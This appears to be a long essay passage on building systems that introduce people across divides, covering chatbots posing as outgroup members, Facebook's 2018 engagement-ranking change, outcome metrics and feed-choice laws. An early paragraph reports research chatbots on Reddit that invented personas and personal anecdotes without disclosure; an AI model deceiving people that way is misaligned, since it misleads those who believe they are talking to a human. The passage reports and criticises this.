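The best-supported reply is that someone else can often do the explaining almost as well, as the Florida canvassing about transgender people suggests. Karl could first talk to a non-Muslim neighbour who supports the mosque, which would leave Amina's evening free.

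### Checking that the partner is a person

A platform with too few willing partners might be tempted to use chatbots instead. In 2025, it emerged that researchers had let chatbots argue with people on Reddit without telling them. The chatbots' instructions allowed them to invent a persona and past experiences, so people who thought they were in direct contact with someone were reading fiction. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) found it "abhorrent" that a research bot's fake personal anecdote could have influenced his opinion. According to Ho (2025), the University of Zurich confirmed that its ethics committee had reviewed the project, whose stated aim was to investigate whether AI could reduce polarization.

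In March 2026, Reddit announced that it would require accounts to prove a human runs them, for example with Face ID, but only if they show signs of automation, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. Permitted bots get a label. Checking only suspicious accounts spares most users the inconvenience, but a new account in a private conversation gives Reddit little behaviour to examine. Face ID also shows only that someone is holding the phone. That person could still paste in a chatbot's answers, and Slashdot notes that Reddit's rules allow people to write posts with AI.

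Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) proposed a more general check in *Personhood credentials*. An issuer, such as a government or a company, confirms once that someone is a real person and gives them a digital credential. When the person joins a service, their device uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that they hold a valid credential without revealing who they are or anything else about them. If each person can get only one credential, the service can also limit them to one account, which would make bans harder to evade.

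World ID, which uses iris scans, is the best-known attempt to verify that users are real, unique people. Dina (2026), in *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*, reports that the money will help expand it across Zoom, Tinder and Docusign. An iris scan is a lot to ask of someone who is only mildly curious about cyclists. It also proves little about the partner, who could be a real, unique person and still lie about being a cyclist.

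### Chatbots that play the other side

Openly labelled chatbots avoid the deception. They also don't get tired or hurt, which partly answers the objection about burdens. One of Hata and colleagues' participants said that even an inappropriate remark wouldn't hurt the other party, and two others said they could ask questions that would have felt intrusive in person.

Such chatbots can reduce hostility, at least briefly. In one experiment by Lira Luttges and colleagues, Democrats who spent ten minutes asking a simulated Republican about environmental policy then rated Republicans' warmth at 29 out of 100. Those who debated cats and dogs with a chatbot, or played Space Invaders, rated it at 17.

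The effect seems to come mainly from information. The simulated Republican understated real Republicans' support for green products by 0.61 SD, a smaller error than Democrats' own underestimate of 1.49 SD. When a language model scored the conversations, the simulated opponents differed from the cats-and-dogs chatbot most in how often they contradicted stereotypes, and less in how friendly they were.

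*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a chatbot's effect on polarization depends heavily on what it is told to say. In the experiment, 1,983 Americans each picked an issue and discussed it with a chatbot that presented itself as a supporter of one party and either agreed or disagreed with them. The comparison group talked to a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them. Talking to a chatbot from the other party that agreed with them made people 4.3 points warmer towards that party. One that disagreed appeared to help about half as much, but the reduction in polarization disappeared when the researchers counted only participants who had correctly identified the chatbot's position. At least four weeks later, no effect on feelings remained.

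The agreeable opponent agreed because the researchers had told it to, whether or not many real members of that party held the view. A platform could use the same method to make any group seem reasonable or horrible. Kim and colleagues regard the chatbot as a research tool, not a substitute for talking to people.

A chatbot that says "we Republicans" still gives a second-hand account, because no Republican decided what it would mention. The model produces its answers from text by all sorts of people, including Republicans' opponents, and follows instructions from whoever runs it. Its account can still be useful, as a fair-minded newspaper article can. But full contact also requires the other person to hear the user. If Dana explains her grievance to a simulated cyclist, no cyclist hears it, whereas if software only helps Dana and the nurse with their wording, they are still talking to each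 other.

Hata and colleagues tried to make their chatbot, GroupEnvoy, more faithful to the people it represented by giving it a discussion that Chinese students in Japan had held among themselves. The chatbot then represented those students to Japanese students. Two reviewers from the Chinese side judged 28 and 29 of its 30 replies faithful to what the students had said or thought. The errors included mixing up different students' life stories and adding things nobody had said.

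Nine Japanese students talked to GroupEnvoy, a chatbot, and eight read the same material as a document. Both groups' attitudes improved, with no significant difference between them, though a sample of 17 was unlikely to reveal one. The interviews suggest that the two formats had different effects. Chatbot users tended to feel less anxious about meeting Chinese students but thought of them as a single group. Most of those who read the document could picture individuals, and half of them said they now wanted more contact.

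A design might combine the two. The nurse could answer drivers' most common questions once, in her own words, and a chatbot could find the relevant answer when Dana asks a question. If the question is new, the chatbot could pass it to the nurse instead of inventing a reply, and she could answer it after her shift or ignore it.

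## What the system should learn from each encounter

Suppose Dana and the nurse talk for forty minutes. The software that introduced them needs a record of how the call went to help it choose the next introductions. If it records only the length of calls, it will favour pairs who talk for a long time, including those who argue. If it records only ratings, it will favour charming partners. After a few thousand introductions, the service will reflect what its operator measured, which may be quite different from what the operator wanted.

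Facebook ran into this problem in 2018, when it set out to reward contact between people.

### How Facebook tried to reward contact

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would favour posts that start conversations, especially between friends and relatives. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) gives the example of a friend asking for recommendations before a trip. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wrote that his product teams would shift their focus from "relevant content" to helping people have "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). He said the change should improve users' well-being, and he expected them to spend less time on Facebook.

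The company also had a less public reason. Likes, comments and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report that draws on internal documents.

Facebook staff had little more than a month to turn "meaningful" into numbers, and Metz describes their method in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. They asked more than 69,000 people in five countries what kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also looked at how many extra posts people wrote after getting more likes or comments. In the resulting scale, a like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30. A comment of about five different words was long enough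 to be significant. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor for how close the two people were, using 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

These points didn't depend on what a comment said. If Dana had told the cyclist in the red-light clip that people like him deserve to be run over, her comment would have earned 9 points (30 × 0.3), as much as thirty likes from strangers. The multiplier also gave the least weight to contact between strangers, so even a friendly exchange between Dana and the nurse would have earned less than a third of the points of an argument between close friends.

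### What went wrong

In autumn 2018, Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts now did best. A BuzzFeed list about white people had drawn 16,000 comments, many from readers who attacked BuzzFeed for publishing it or argued with each other about race, while BuzzFeed's articles on animals and self-care had trouble getting noticed. A Polish political party told Facebook's researchers that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change in how Facebook ranked posts. Facebook's data scientists concluded that the heavy weight on reshares made angry voices louder. One researcher wrote in December 2019 that many things that generate engagement leave users "divided and depressed", according to CBS News.

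Some of this testimony comes from people with a motive. BuzzFeed had lost traffic, and a party that runs a nasty campaign may be glad to blame Facebook. Three studies by researchers outside the company also suggest that the change did harm, though each leaves room for doubt:

- Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2026), in *Ranking for engagement*, link the change to more extreme views and more affective polarization in Italy and the United States. They use survey data, and other political events of those years could have had similar effects.
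- Shaw, in *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement*, finds that the change connected American users more tightly with people who shared their politics, and that they then engaged more with unreliable and divisive news. He attributes the second effect to the first, but Facebook changed the weights on comments and reshares at the same time.
- Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, examined posts by pages and groups that about 1,100 Americans followed. The political share of these posts was 15.5% higher in the first year than earlier trends predicted, and 22.1% higher by the fourth. The team thinks Facebook filtered out non-political posts. But it counted what pages published, not what users saw, so pages may simply have published less about other subjects.

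Facebook tested its stated aim directly in 2018 by surveying 100,000 people, some of whom had spent six months without the new ranking. It found no difference in general well-being between them and the rest, but daily use of the platform mostly improved and the fall in comments slowed. The change therefore did more for the company's second aim than for the one it had announced.

### What Facebook changed

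In spring 2020, Facebook stopped boosting posts about politics and health based on the comments and reshares it expected them to get as they spread from user to user. Staff proposed extending this to other subjects. Zuckerberg was open to a test but said Facebook wouldn't launch the change if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact", according to an internal memo that Hagey and Horwitz quote. MSI stood for meaningful social interactions. By then, Facebook was protecting MSI points for their own sake, although they were supposed to measure progress towards well-being.

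Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, track the weight of the "angry" emoji in Facebook's ranking over the same years. It counted as five likes in 2017, four in 2018, and one and a half in 2020, until Facebook cut it to zero that September. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were as active as before. Facebook also stopped counting single-character comments. People had been pushing posts up the feed by commenting with a full stop, which had counted as fifteen likes.

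*Political Content in Feeds* (Stepanov and Gupta, 2021) reports that Facebook began putting less weight on predicted comments and shares for political posts in 2021 and had applied this worldwide by July 2022. In 2023, Facebook said it was giving more weight to users' survey responses. Meta revised its approach to political content again in January 2025, so those weights may have changed.

The company rejected much of the criticism. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice-president for global affairs, called the claim that it systematically ignored inconvenient research "just plain false" in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (2021). He was answering a series of articles and didn't discuss the 2018 change.

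### Seven things a system could measure

A service that arranges conversations can observe more than comments and reshares. The table compares seven possible signals. Nobody seems to have published figures on how often each would occur, so the frequencies in the table are rough guesses.

| Signal | How often it arrives | How late | How it could mislead or be open to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | After almost every invitation | Hours or days | The operator oversells the meeting or proposes people who nearly agree |
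| Length of talk | After every conversation | At once | People stay for the payment, or quarrel at length |
| Each partner's rating | After most conversations | Minutes | People are polite, or punish a partner for their opinions |
| Wish to meet again | After most conversations | Minutes | Saying yes costs nothing |
| Later unprompted contact | For a minority of pairs | Weeks | One person pesters the other |
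| Accuracy of beliefs about the other group | When people take a quiz before and after | Days or weeks | People look up the answers |
| Survey on attitudes | From the few who reply | Weeks or months | People guess what the operator hopes to hear |

Acceptance is the most common signal, but it reflects what Dana expected of the nurse, not how the meeting went. How long people talk is better evidence if they can leave freely. However, a call can also run long because people are arguing, and Facebook's comments have the same weakness as a signal.

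The system can use ratings to tell a fight from a friendly talk. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop where staff from seven large platforms discussed similar questions about posts, such as "Is this post worth your time?" Five of the seven platforms already used the answers in ranking, although the Knight-Georgetown Institute calls the practice "far from pervasive". Several participants said that people rarely choose anything below 4 on a five-point scale. YouTube has tried to get round this with a scale that runs from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". People also answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make people angry.

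The system should ask both people to rate each conversation. Facebook counted angry reactions in a post's favour for years, although its research eventually found that people consistently disliked receiving them. Someone who enjoys baiting cyclists might give every conversation with one five stars, and the system would learn of the problem only from the cyclists' ratings. Ratings should stay private, or people will give high marks in the hope of getting them back.

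The wish to meet again is more informative if saying yes means booking a time, such as next Tuesday at seven.

Later contact that nobody prompted is harder to fake. Facebook once tried something similar, according to Merrill and Oremus. It showed some people more often in the feeds of randomly chosen friends, then stopped and checked whether the pairs kept communicating. A matching service would have to count only exchanges in which both people write, so that it doesn't mistake one person's unanswered messages for friendship. It would also miss pairs who swap phone numbers and leave the app. If it counted them as failures, it might learn to avoid the introductions that worked best.

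Testing how accurately users estimate a group's views can reveal a fault that measuring how much they like the group would miss. Suppose 60% of the town's cyclists want to remove parking spaces for a bicycle lane, and Dana thinks 90% do. The software introduces her to three cyclists because drivers rate them highly, and none of the three cares about parking. Dana now likes cyclists more, but she thinks only 20% want the parking removed, so her error has grown from 30 percentage points to 40. To catch this, the operator would need to ask a representative sample of cyclists what they want, and change the quiz often enough that nobody can memorise it.

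### Using quick signals to predict slow ones

Slow signals matter because quick ones can mislead. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook removed several measures of quality from some users' ranking. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, then recovered and rose above that of a comparison group within three months. A conversation could look better at first than it does later, since the warmth that follows a pleasant chat about a perfect day can vanish within months.

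Slow signals are scarce. An operator needs about 1,600 survey answers for each kind of introduction to tell reliably whether one reduces hostility by 0.1 SD more than another. If a quarter of people reply, 6,400 people must complete each kind of conversation. A platform with millions of users could manage that, but My Country Talks would have trouble comparing more than a few designs.

Platforms partly make up for this by training a model on the answers they have to predict everyone else's. A matching service could do the same, predicting next month's survey from tonight's ratings, the length of the call and whether both people booked a second one, but it shouldn't expect much precision. One platform told the workshop that its predictions of survey answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real ones, so they accounted for only about 4% of the variation. That may be accurate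 enough to compare averages across thousands of introductions, but the predictions are little help in judging whether the nurse was right for Dana.

Evidence from the workshop also supports asking narrow questions. Changes to ranking usually move broad measures, such as well-being or polarization, by less than 0.05 standard deviations within six months. Platforms had more success changing specific experiences, such as teenagers receiving unwanted messages from strangers. Answers to "Did your partner let you finish?" are therefore likely to show a difference long before answers to "How do you feel about cyclists?"

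### A simple objective

Whatever signals an operator collects, it has to combine them into one number before the software can choose between invitations. A simple version is:

value of an invitation = p × (b₁ + b₂) − h

Here p is the chance that the invitation leads to a conversation, b₁ is the expected benefit to the person invited, and b₂ is the expected benefit to the partner. The expected harm, h, is the chance of something going wrong multiplied by how bad it would be. Maximising acceptances amounts to maximising p and ignoring the other terms.

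Suppose some cyclists have already agreed to talk, and the software has to choose which drivers to invite. Mildly partisan drivers accept 20% of invitations, and talking reduces each one's hostility by 0.2 standard deviations. Hostile drivers accept only 10%, but talking reduces each one's hostility by 0.5 standard deviations, in line with the larger gains among hostile people in Brazil. For now, this example leaves out the cyclists' benefit and any harm.

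| | Mild drivers | Hostile drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations per 1,000 invitations | 200 | 100 |
| Gain per driver who talks | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Gain per invitation | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Training on acceptance favours the mild drivers by two to one, even though inviting the hostile ones produces more total benefit. The feedback loop then widens the gap. Suppose the software first sends half its invitations to each group, then divides them in proportion to the acceptances in the previous round. The mild drivers' share rises to 67%, then 80%, then 89%. Over those three rounds, the operator would see an apparent improvement as the overall acceptance rate climbs from 15% to nearly 19%, but the benefit per invitation falls from 0.045 to 0.041.

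Counting what the cyclists gain or lose can reverse the result. If a cyclist gains 0.1 from talking to a mild driver and nothing from talking to a hostile one, the total gain per invitation becomes 0.06 for mild drivers and 0.05 for hostile ones. The gap widens if some conversations upset the cyclist badly enough to count as a loss of 2. If this happens in one conversation in 100 with a mild driver and four in 100 with a hostile one, the expected harm per invitation is 0.004 (0.2 × 0.01 × 2) for mild drivers and 0.008 for hostile ones, which reduces the totals to 0.056 and 0.042.

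These margins are small and the inputs are guesses, so an operator shouldn't trust the ranking of the two groups without good data on b₂ and h. Those are the numbers it is most likely to lack if it surveys only the people whose attitudes it hopes to change.

### Learning about people who say no

Only people who accept an invitation can rate the conversation. In the example, one hostile driver in ten accepts, so the system has data on how that driver responded to a cyclist but none on the other nine. Some of the worst conversations may also go unrated, because a person who hangs up in disgust is unlikely to fill in a form.

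The software's past choices also leave gaps in its records. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated communities of 100 users whose recommender systems learned from behaviour that earlier recommendations had already shaped. The users' choices became more alike without making them better off, and those who benefited least had converged the most. The simulated users were choosing items, but the same problem would arise with choosing conversation partners. If a service has mostly introduced mild drivers, it has hardly any records of hostile ones, and its predictions about hostile drivers will be little better than guesses. Testing a new matching method on those records doesn't help, because such tests favour methods that resemble the old one.

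The operator could fill part of the gap by sending 5% of invitations to pairs picked at random, after excluding anyone who has failed a safety check or opted out of the topic. If a random invitation is worth 0.03 and a regular one 0.05, the total benefit falls by 2%. The operator would learn how often people accept invitations that the software would not otherwise have sent, and how the resulting conversations go.

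Even with random invitations, the operator doesn't learn what the people who decline would have gained. It could estimate this for some of them by randomly varying the payment for accepting. Suppose 10% of hostile drivers accept without pay and gain 0.5 on average, while 20% accept for a small fee and gain 0.6 on average. If payment doesn't change how a conversation goes, the additional 10% must have gained about 0.7 on average. This would suggest that results from unpaid volunteers understate what the service could do. The operator still wouldn't know what people who refuse at any price would have gained.

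The operator also needs to know what would have happened without the conversation, since feelings about cyclists can change for other reasons, such as a bad accident in the news. It could ask a random half of those who accept to wait a month, then survey both halves before the waiting half talks. About 64 answers from each half would usually be enough to detect a gain of 0.5 SD. Comparing everyone invited with everyone not invited would take about 6,400 answers from each group, because nine in ten invited people never talk, which shrinks the average difference to 0.05 SD.

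### Who decides what counts as a benefit

The 0.5 in the example is a drop in hostility that the hostile drivers never asked for. They might say that a company has no business adjusting their opinion of cyclists.

In 2012, Facebook made some users' feeds more positive or more negative to see whether the users' own posts would change to match. The experiment raised ethical concerns when it became public two years later. A matching system that trained on users' attitudes would run a similar experiment continuously. It might learn that a user is easiest to win over late at night or after a bad day, and time its invitations accordingly.

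Existing feeds also affect how people feel about each other, so an operator can't avoid influence by refusing to measure it. But searching for whatever changes people's attitudes most is different from changing them as a side effect. A company that can reliably make drivers like cyclists could use the same software to make voters like a candidate.

Less hostility isn't always a benefit. If Amina's neighbours campaign against her mosque, she may have good reason to feel cold towards them, and a system that counts her warming to them as a success may be rewarding resignation. Facebook's employees had a similar argument about the angry emoji, and one pointed out that posts that make people angry might be essential to protests against corrupt governments.

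People will also suspect the operator of taking sides. Brad Parscale, who ran Donald Trump's digital campaign in 2016, told Hagey and Horwitz that "healthy" was Facebook's "cover word" for limiting the spread of conservative videos. Facebook's habits made such suspicion more credible. Staff choosing between zero and half a point for the angry reaction asked the communications department which was more "externally defendable", according to a document Metz quotes. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try out survey questions until it finds an innocuous one that justifies a more controversial change.

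An operator could answer some of this by stating its aim in the invitation. If Dana would refuse to join a service that openly aimed to make drivers and cyclists less hostile, the operator shouldn't pursue that aim without telling her. It could also let users pick their own goal, such as making friends or finding out what the other side wants. But most people keep the default setting. Meta found that 0.72% of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to switch the feature on, compared with 35% when it was on by default. So the operator would still choose the goal for most users by setting the default, unless it let a panel of drivers and cyclists choose the default and required a majority of each group.

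It is probably most defensible to train the software on what participants say about the conversation and to use attitude surveys only as an occasional check for harm. Dana can judge whether the nurse treated her with respect and whether the evening was worthwhile. The system can then use her answers to choose her next partner without anyone having to score her politics.

This would give up some of the benefit in the example if hostile people rate their conversations lower than others do. In Brazil their ratings were, if anything, lower, but they had also expected much worse. Asking "Was it better than you expected?" might therefore direct some invitations to hostile people without anyone having to identify them. An operator could still inflate the scores by making the invitation sound grim, although fewer people would then accept.

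## Why platforms and users would adopt such a system

An operator that picks introductions for the good of both people still has to pay for servers, moderators and perhaps the participants. Most social media companies cover their costs with advertising. Belfer Center's *Can Algorithmic Recommendation Systems Be Good For Democracy?* (2022), a blog post by Ovadya, describes how ranking by predicted engagement raises revenue by keeping people in the product longer, so that they see more advertisements. A conversation between Dana and the nurse doesn't fit that business model well.

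Suppose the nurse spends ten minutes writing her post about cycling home, and 10,000 drivers spend half a minute each reading it, for a total of 5,000 minutes. If the platform shows one advertisement a minute and earns a cent from each (invented figures), the post brings in $50. If she talks to Dana for forty minutes instead, the two of them spend a total of 80 minutes on the platform, which would earn 80 cents if they tolerated advertisements during the call.

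Paying people to talk looks even worse on these figures. The Brazilians in Blattner and Rasocha's experiment wanted $8.40 on average to have a political conversation with an opponent. At a cent a minute, a platform would need fourteen hours of scrolling to earn that much.

Ovadya accepts that moving away from engagement ranking might hurt a company's figures, at least in the short run and especially if its competitors stick with sensational posts. He thinks governments or shareholders may have to apply pressure. He also thinks ranking by patterns of approval could help companies by cutting the cost of moderation and avoiding some fights with governments over which posts to remove. Introductions don't offer that saving, because a company that connects strangers by video needs more moderators. Since the Omegle case, it also has to worry about being sued over the pairing itself.

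Companies still have some reason to be interested. Total time spent barely changed in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, and Facebook found that users whose ranking ignored quality were less active two years later. Someone who has made a friend through an app also has a reason to open it that a competitor can't easily copy. But friends can swap phone numbers and leave, so a company might pay for the costly work of introducing them and then lose them as customers.

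### Too few people to match

A new matching service also faces a cold start problem, because it is useless until enough people join, and people have little reason to join before then.

Suppose Dana signs up for a service where half of the other users are cyclists. One cyclist in ten is free when she is, and there is a 16% chance that both she and any given cyclist accept the introduction. Each of the other users then has a 0.8% chance of being a partner for her (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.16). The middle column of the table shows her chance of finding at least one partner. The last column assumes everyone has agreed to keep the same evening free.

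| Other users | People free at different times | Everyone free on the same evening |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12% | 74% |
| 50 | 33% | 98% |
| 500 | 98% | Almost 100% |

With 50 other users, about a third of people find someone. If the rest leave, those who remain have about 16 others to choose from, and their chances drop to 12%. The service can lose all its users this way even if nobody disliked a conversation. The real chances would be even lower, since several drivers may want to be matched with the same cyclist.

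Agreeing on an evening helps Dana as much as a tenfold increase in users would. This is presumably one reason Germany Talks began with a single day and only later matched people as they arrived. Omegle instead kept waits short by accepting almost any pair of visitors. A service that pairs only people who disagree, consent and share a language would need far more visitors than Omegle did to keep waits as short.

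A feed is easier to start than a system that introduces people because it can show posts from an existing network. One good author can give the first thousand readers something to read.

### MySky, a feed with a slider

GreenEarth, the project that members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team set up on Bluesky, has taken this easier route. More than 60,000 people were using its feed, MySky, by the end of August 2026 (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026, *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed*).

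MySky can take posts from four sources, which users can adjust: people the user follows, posts those people have liked, authors or topics the user has engaged with before, and posts that are popular elsewhere on Bluesky. The software then scores each post for constructiveness. Like the Challenge's most promising ranking, the score rewards qualities such as curiosity and respect and penalizes scapegoating and toxicity. An angry post can still score well if it helps people relate to each other across a disagreement.

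The software combines this score with a prediction of how engaging the post will be, and the user decides how much each should count. A weighted average is the simplest way to do that:

score = (1 − w) × E + w × C

E is predicted engagement, C is constructiveness, and w is the position of the user's slider, from 0 to 1. Of Dana's two posts, the clip mocking cyclists scored 0.403 for engagement under X's formula and the nurse's post scored 0.147. On the tone measure from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the clip might get −0.35 and the nurse's post 0.45. The clip ranks first with the slider at 0, but the nurse's post overtakes it once w passes about 0.24, so Dana wouldn't have to give up much of what makes a feed engaging.

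Dana would have to want to move the slider, though. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted tweets by what people said they wanted to see, attacks on the outgroup stayed about as common as before. MySky's users are also unlike most people, because they sought out a constructive feed on a fairly small network. And the slider can only rank posts that the four sources supply. If Dana follows only drivers, the nurse's post reaches her only if a driver has liked it, it is popular, or she has already shown an interest in the subject.

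A feature called "Why Am I Seeing This?" explains why a post appeared. Tech and Social Cohesion points out that few people will audit a recommender system, but most can read an explanation and move a slider.

MySky doesn't seem to have published retention figures, and the number of users means little without them. If 2% of its 60,000 users stopped opening the feed each week and nobody new arrived, about 35,000 would be left after half a year; at 10% a week, fewer than 4,000 would be left. Blacksky, a Bluesky feed for Black community building, had well over 250,000 users in May 2025, according to Berkman Klein Center's *Why Bluesky Is Letting Users Write Their Own Social Media Rules* (2025). People evidently will adopt an independent feed in large numbers, at least when it offers them a community of their own, which is nearly the opposite of meeting an outgroup.

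The scoring also has a practical problem. MySky's constructiveness score builds on classifiers developed through Perspective API, the Jigsaw service that rates the tone of text. That service will end after 31 December 2026, with no direct help for users moving to an alternative, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. If MySky still depends on it, the team has less than four weeks left to replace it.

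A language model could do the scoring, as it did in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X. But a new scorer may rate the same posts differently. The same slider setting would then produce a different feed, and the Challenge's results for the old scorer might not carry over. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from the closure for other researchers whose measurements depend on one company's tool.

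In the longer term, MySky's developers want to find friction within a community, work out which groups are talking past each other, and look for people or posts that can connect them. They would consider who responds well to a post and where those people sit in the network, as well as the post's wording. This is closer to diverse approval than the present score is. The feed could also adapt to each place, since the divides in Philadelphia won't be the same as those in Lagos or Karachi.

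Finding people who connect groups comes close to introducing them, but recommending the nurse's account to every driver in town would leave her to handle all the replies. To arrange conversations, MySky would have to ask her first and track how many she had time for.

### Five routes to users

A feed is one of several ways to bring such a system to people. The table compares five, describing the usual arrangement for each, though real projects mix them.

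| Route | Who would pay | Where enough people come from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting in a large platform | Advertisers | They are already there | The company earns from time spent |
| Independent feed | Donors or subscribers | It borrows posts from a network | It shows posts and arranges nothing |
| Newspaper event | Publishers and sponsors | Readers, on an agreed date | Months can pass between events |
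| Service for schools or employers | The institution | A class or staff, at a set hour | Members may be too alike |
| Paid meeting app | Participants | Fixed evenings in large cities | Those who would pay may need it least |

A large platform could reach the most people, but how many would depend largely on whether the feature was on by default. When Meta let people hide the number of likes on posts, almost fifty times as many did so if the feature was on from the start. At Meta's rates, a platform with ten million users would have 3.5 million people using the feature if it was on by default and 72,000 if it was optional. Talking to an opponent is far more demanding than hiding a number, so even 72,000 may be optimistic. A company can also lose interest, and X has apparently published nothing about its pilot since July 2025.

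Newspapers such as Zeit Online can put invitations to a conversation event in articles about a dispute, where readers are already thinking about it. The publisher gets stories out of the event and can use shared software such as My Country Talks instead of building its own. Between events, however, a reader who enjoyed the first conversation may have no way to find a second.

Schools and universities can supply people who would never have volunteered. This matters because in Brazil, the people most inclined to volunteer had the least to gain. Schools and universities also solve the problem of having too few people available at once when a system launches, because a class of thirty is free at the same hour every week. Sway and Tango have both spread this way. But if most students in a class lean the same way, the class can form only a few mixed pairs. Linking classes at different universities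 would help, as ENHANCE did with its dialogue week.

Employers could in principle do the same, but a junior employee matched with a manager to discuss abortion wouldn't be talking as an equal and couldn't easily decline. Employers would do better to match people from different sites who have no power over each other.

Paid apps that arrange meetings between strangers have to persuade people to pay for something that most people want to be paid to do when the meeting is political. They do this by selling the meeting as an evening out. Timeleft, for instance, seats small groups of strangers together for dinner on Wednesdays. The fixed day serves the same purpose as the fixed evening in the example above.

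A dinner app could mix groups without advertising it. In a town where 20% of customers are cyclists, a driver seated at random with five other people would have at least one cyclist at the table 67% of the time. The software could raise that to nearly 100% by spreading the cyclists out. The driver might still go home without learning that she had sat next to a cyclist, and then her opinion of cyclists probably wouldn't change. A card on the table with a question about how everyone got there that evening might be enough for her to find out.

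The paying customers of an app that arranges dinners between strangers are people who like meeting new people, and those who make friends at one dinner may not pay for another. The app therefore has to keep finding new customers, as dating services do.

### Australia gives users a choice of feed

Governments can change what large platforms are required to offer. On 8 September 2026, Australia published a draft law that would require platforms to notify new and existing users and ask them to choose their default feed. Users could choose either content that the platform recommends or posts from the friends and creators they follow (Prime Minister of Australia, *My feed, My Way*, 2026). The choice would be for people over 16, since Australia already bars younger children from social media.

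On 25 November, Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care law, which provides the legal basis for this choice. The votes were 97 to 43 in the lower house and 36 to 23 in the Senate, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). A deal with the Greens raised the maximum penalty to the greater of A$109.2 million and 5% of a company's worldwide turnover.

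News reports have often overstated the change. *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026) described the plan as making algorithms opt-in, and its summary referred to a switch to chronological defaults. *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) said that platforms would have to let users turn algorithms off. But *Australia's online safety vote puts the default social feed in users' hands* (GeekRadar, 2026) explains that the option determines which accounts' posts appear, not how the platform orders them. A platform could apparently still rank posts from followed accounts by predicted engagement.

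Nothing will change immediately, because the government has announced a 12-month transition for the wider law and is still consulting on the rules for which services must offer the choice and how the controls will work.

The practical benefit is that a user's choice of feed should last. Many apps already have a tab for followed accounts but return people to recommendations on their next visit. *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that most experts would have gone further and kept recommendations off unless the user asked for them. The law may not survive. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called it "authoritarian" and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election, and the American ambassador said vaguely defined harms would push platforms to censor lawful speech. Both objected mainly to the wider duty to prevent harm,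 not to the choice of feed.

### Mosseri's objection

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, argued against chronological feeds at a briefing for Australian journalists on 10 September 2026. He said that engagement can fall by as much as 50% and that satisfaction drops sharply (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). He said such a feed "ends up getting overwhelmed with content from companies, brands, and publishers". He also said that creators who rely on the app to reach an audience would suffer (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram Chief warns against eliminating algorithms*).

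Constantin replies that the law's supporters want lower engagement, since they regard time on the platform as part of the harm. She takes the point about brands more seriously, but adds that Instagram helped create the problem, because professional accounts learned from its ranking to post a lot. They would keep doing so for a while after the ranking was removed.

Her reply doesn't address satisfaction. If people say they enjoy a feed less, that is a loss for them as well as for Meta. The claim is plausible for Instagram, where friends' content takes up so little of people's time that a feed without strangers' videos would remove most of what they now watch. Friends who have moved to group chats also won't start posting again just because a law has changed.

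Milli and colleagues' participants also slightly preferred Twitter's ranking overall, though not for political tweets. But Mosseri's figure is an upper limit, and people who choose the following feed will probably like it better than people a company moves there for a test.

### What a chronological feed leaves out

Dana doesn't follow the nurse, so if she chooses the feed of followed accounts, she won't see the nurse's post, or any other stranger's, unless someone she follows reposts it. She'll still see posts from the driver who films cyclists at red lights, because she follows him, and if the feed is strictly chronological, he gains from posting more often. She may see less anger overall, since ranking increased it in Milli and colleagues' audit, but she would learn about cyclists almost entirely second-hand.

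The order of posts doesn't seem to be the root of the trouble. Ovadya notes in the Belfer Center post that messaging apps show messages in chronological order, and that there are signs of many of the same problems on these apps in Kenya, India and Brazil.

A chronological feed also has no way to find someone who differs from Dana, ask whether that person is willing to talk, schedule a time when both are free, or learn from how the conversation went. It can leave users more time for a service that makes introductions, because they spend less of the evening on the feed. But nothing suggests that they would spend that time talking to cyclists, and when Meta tested chronological feeds in 2020, some users spent it on TikTok and YouTube.

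First Principles Policy (2026) argues in *Duty of choice* that picking between two feeds gives people no real control over how a platform selects posts. Bluesky's Attie tool already lets people build a feed by describing it in ordinary language (Perez, *Bluesky leans into AI with Attie, an app for building custom feeds*). Dana could ask for posts by cyclists about their daily rides, without insults. If Australia's rules let users make a feed like that their default on large platforms, independent developers could reach people who will never join Bluesky.

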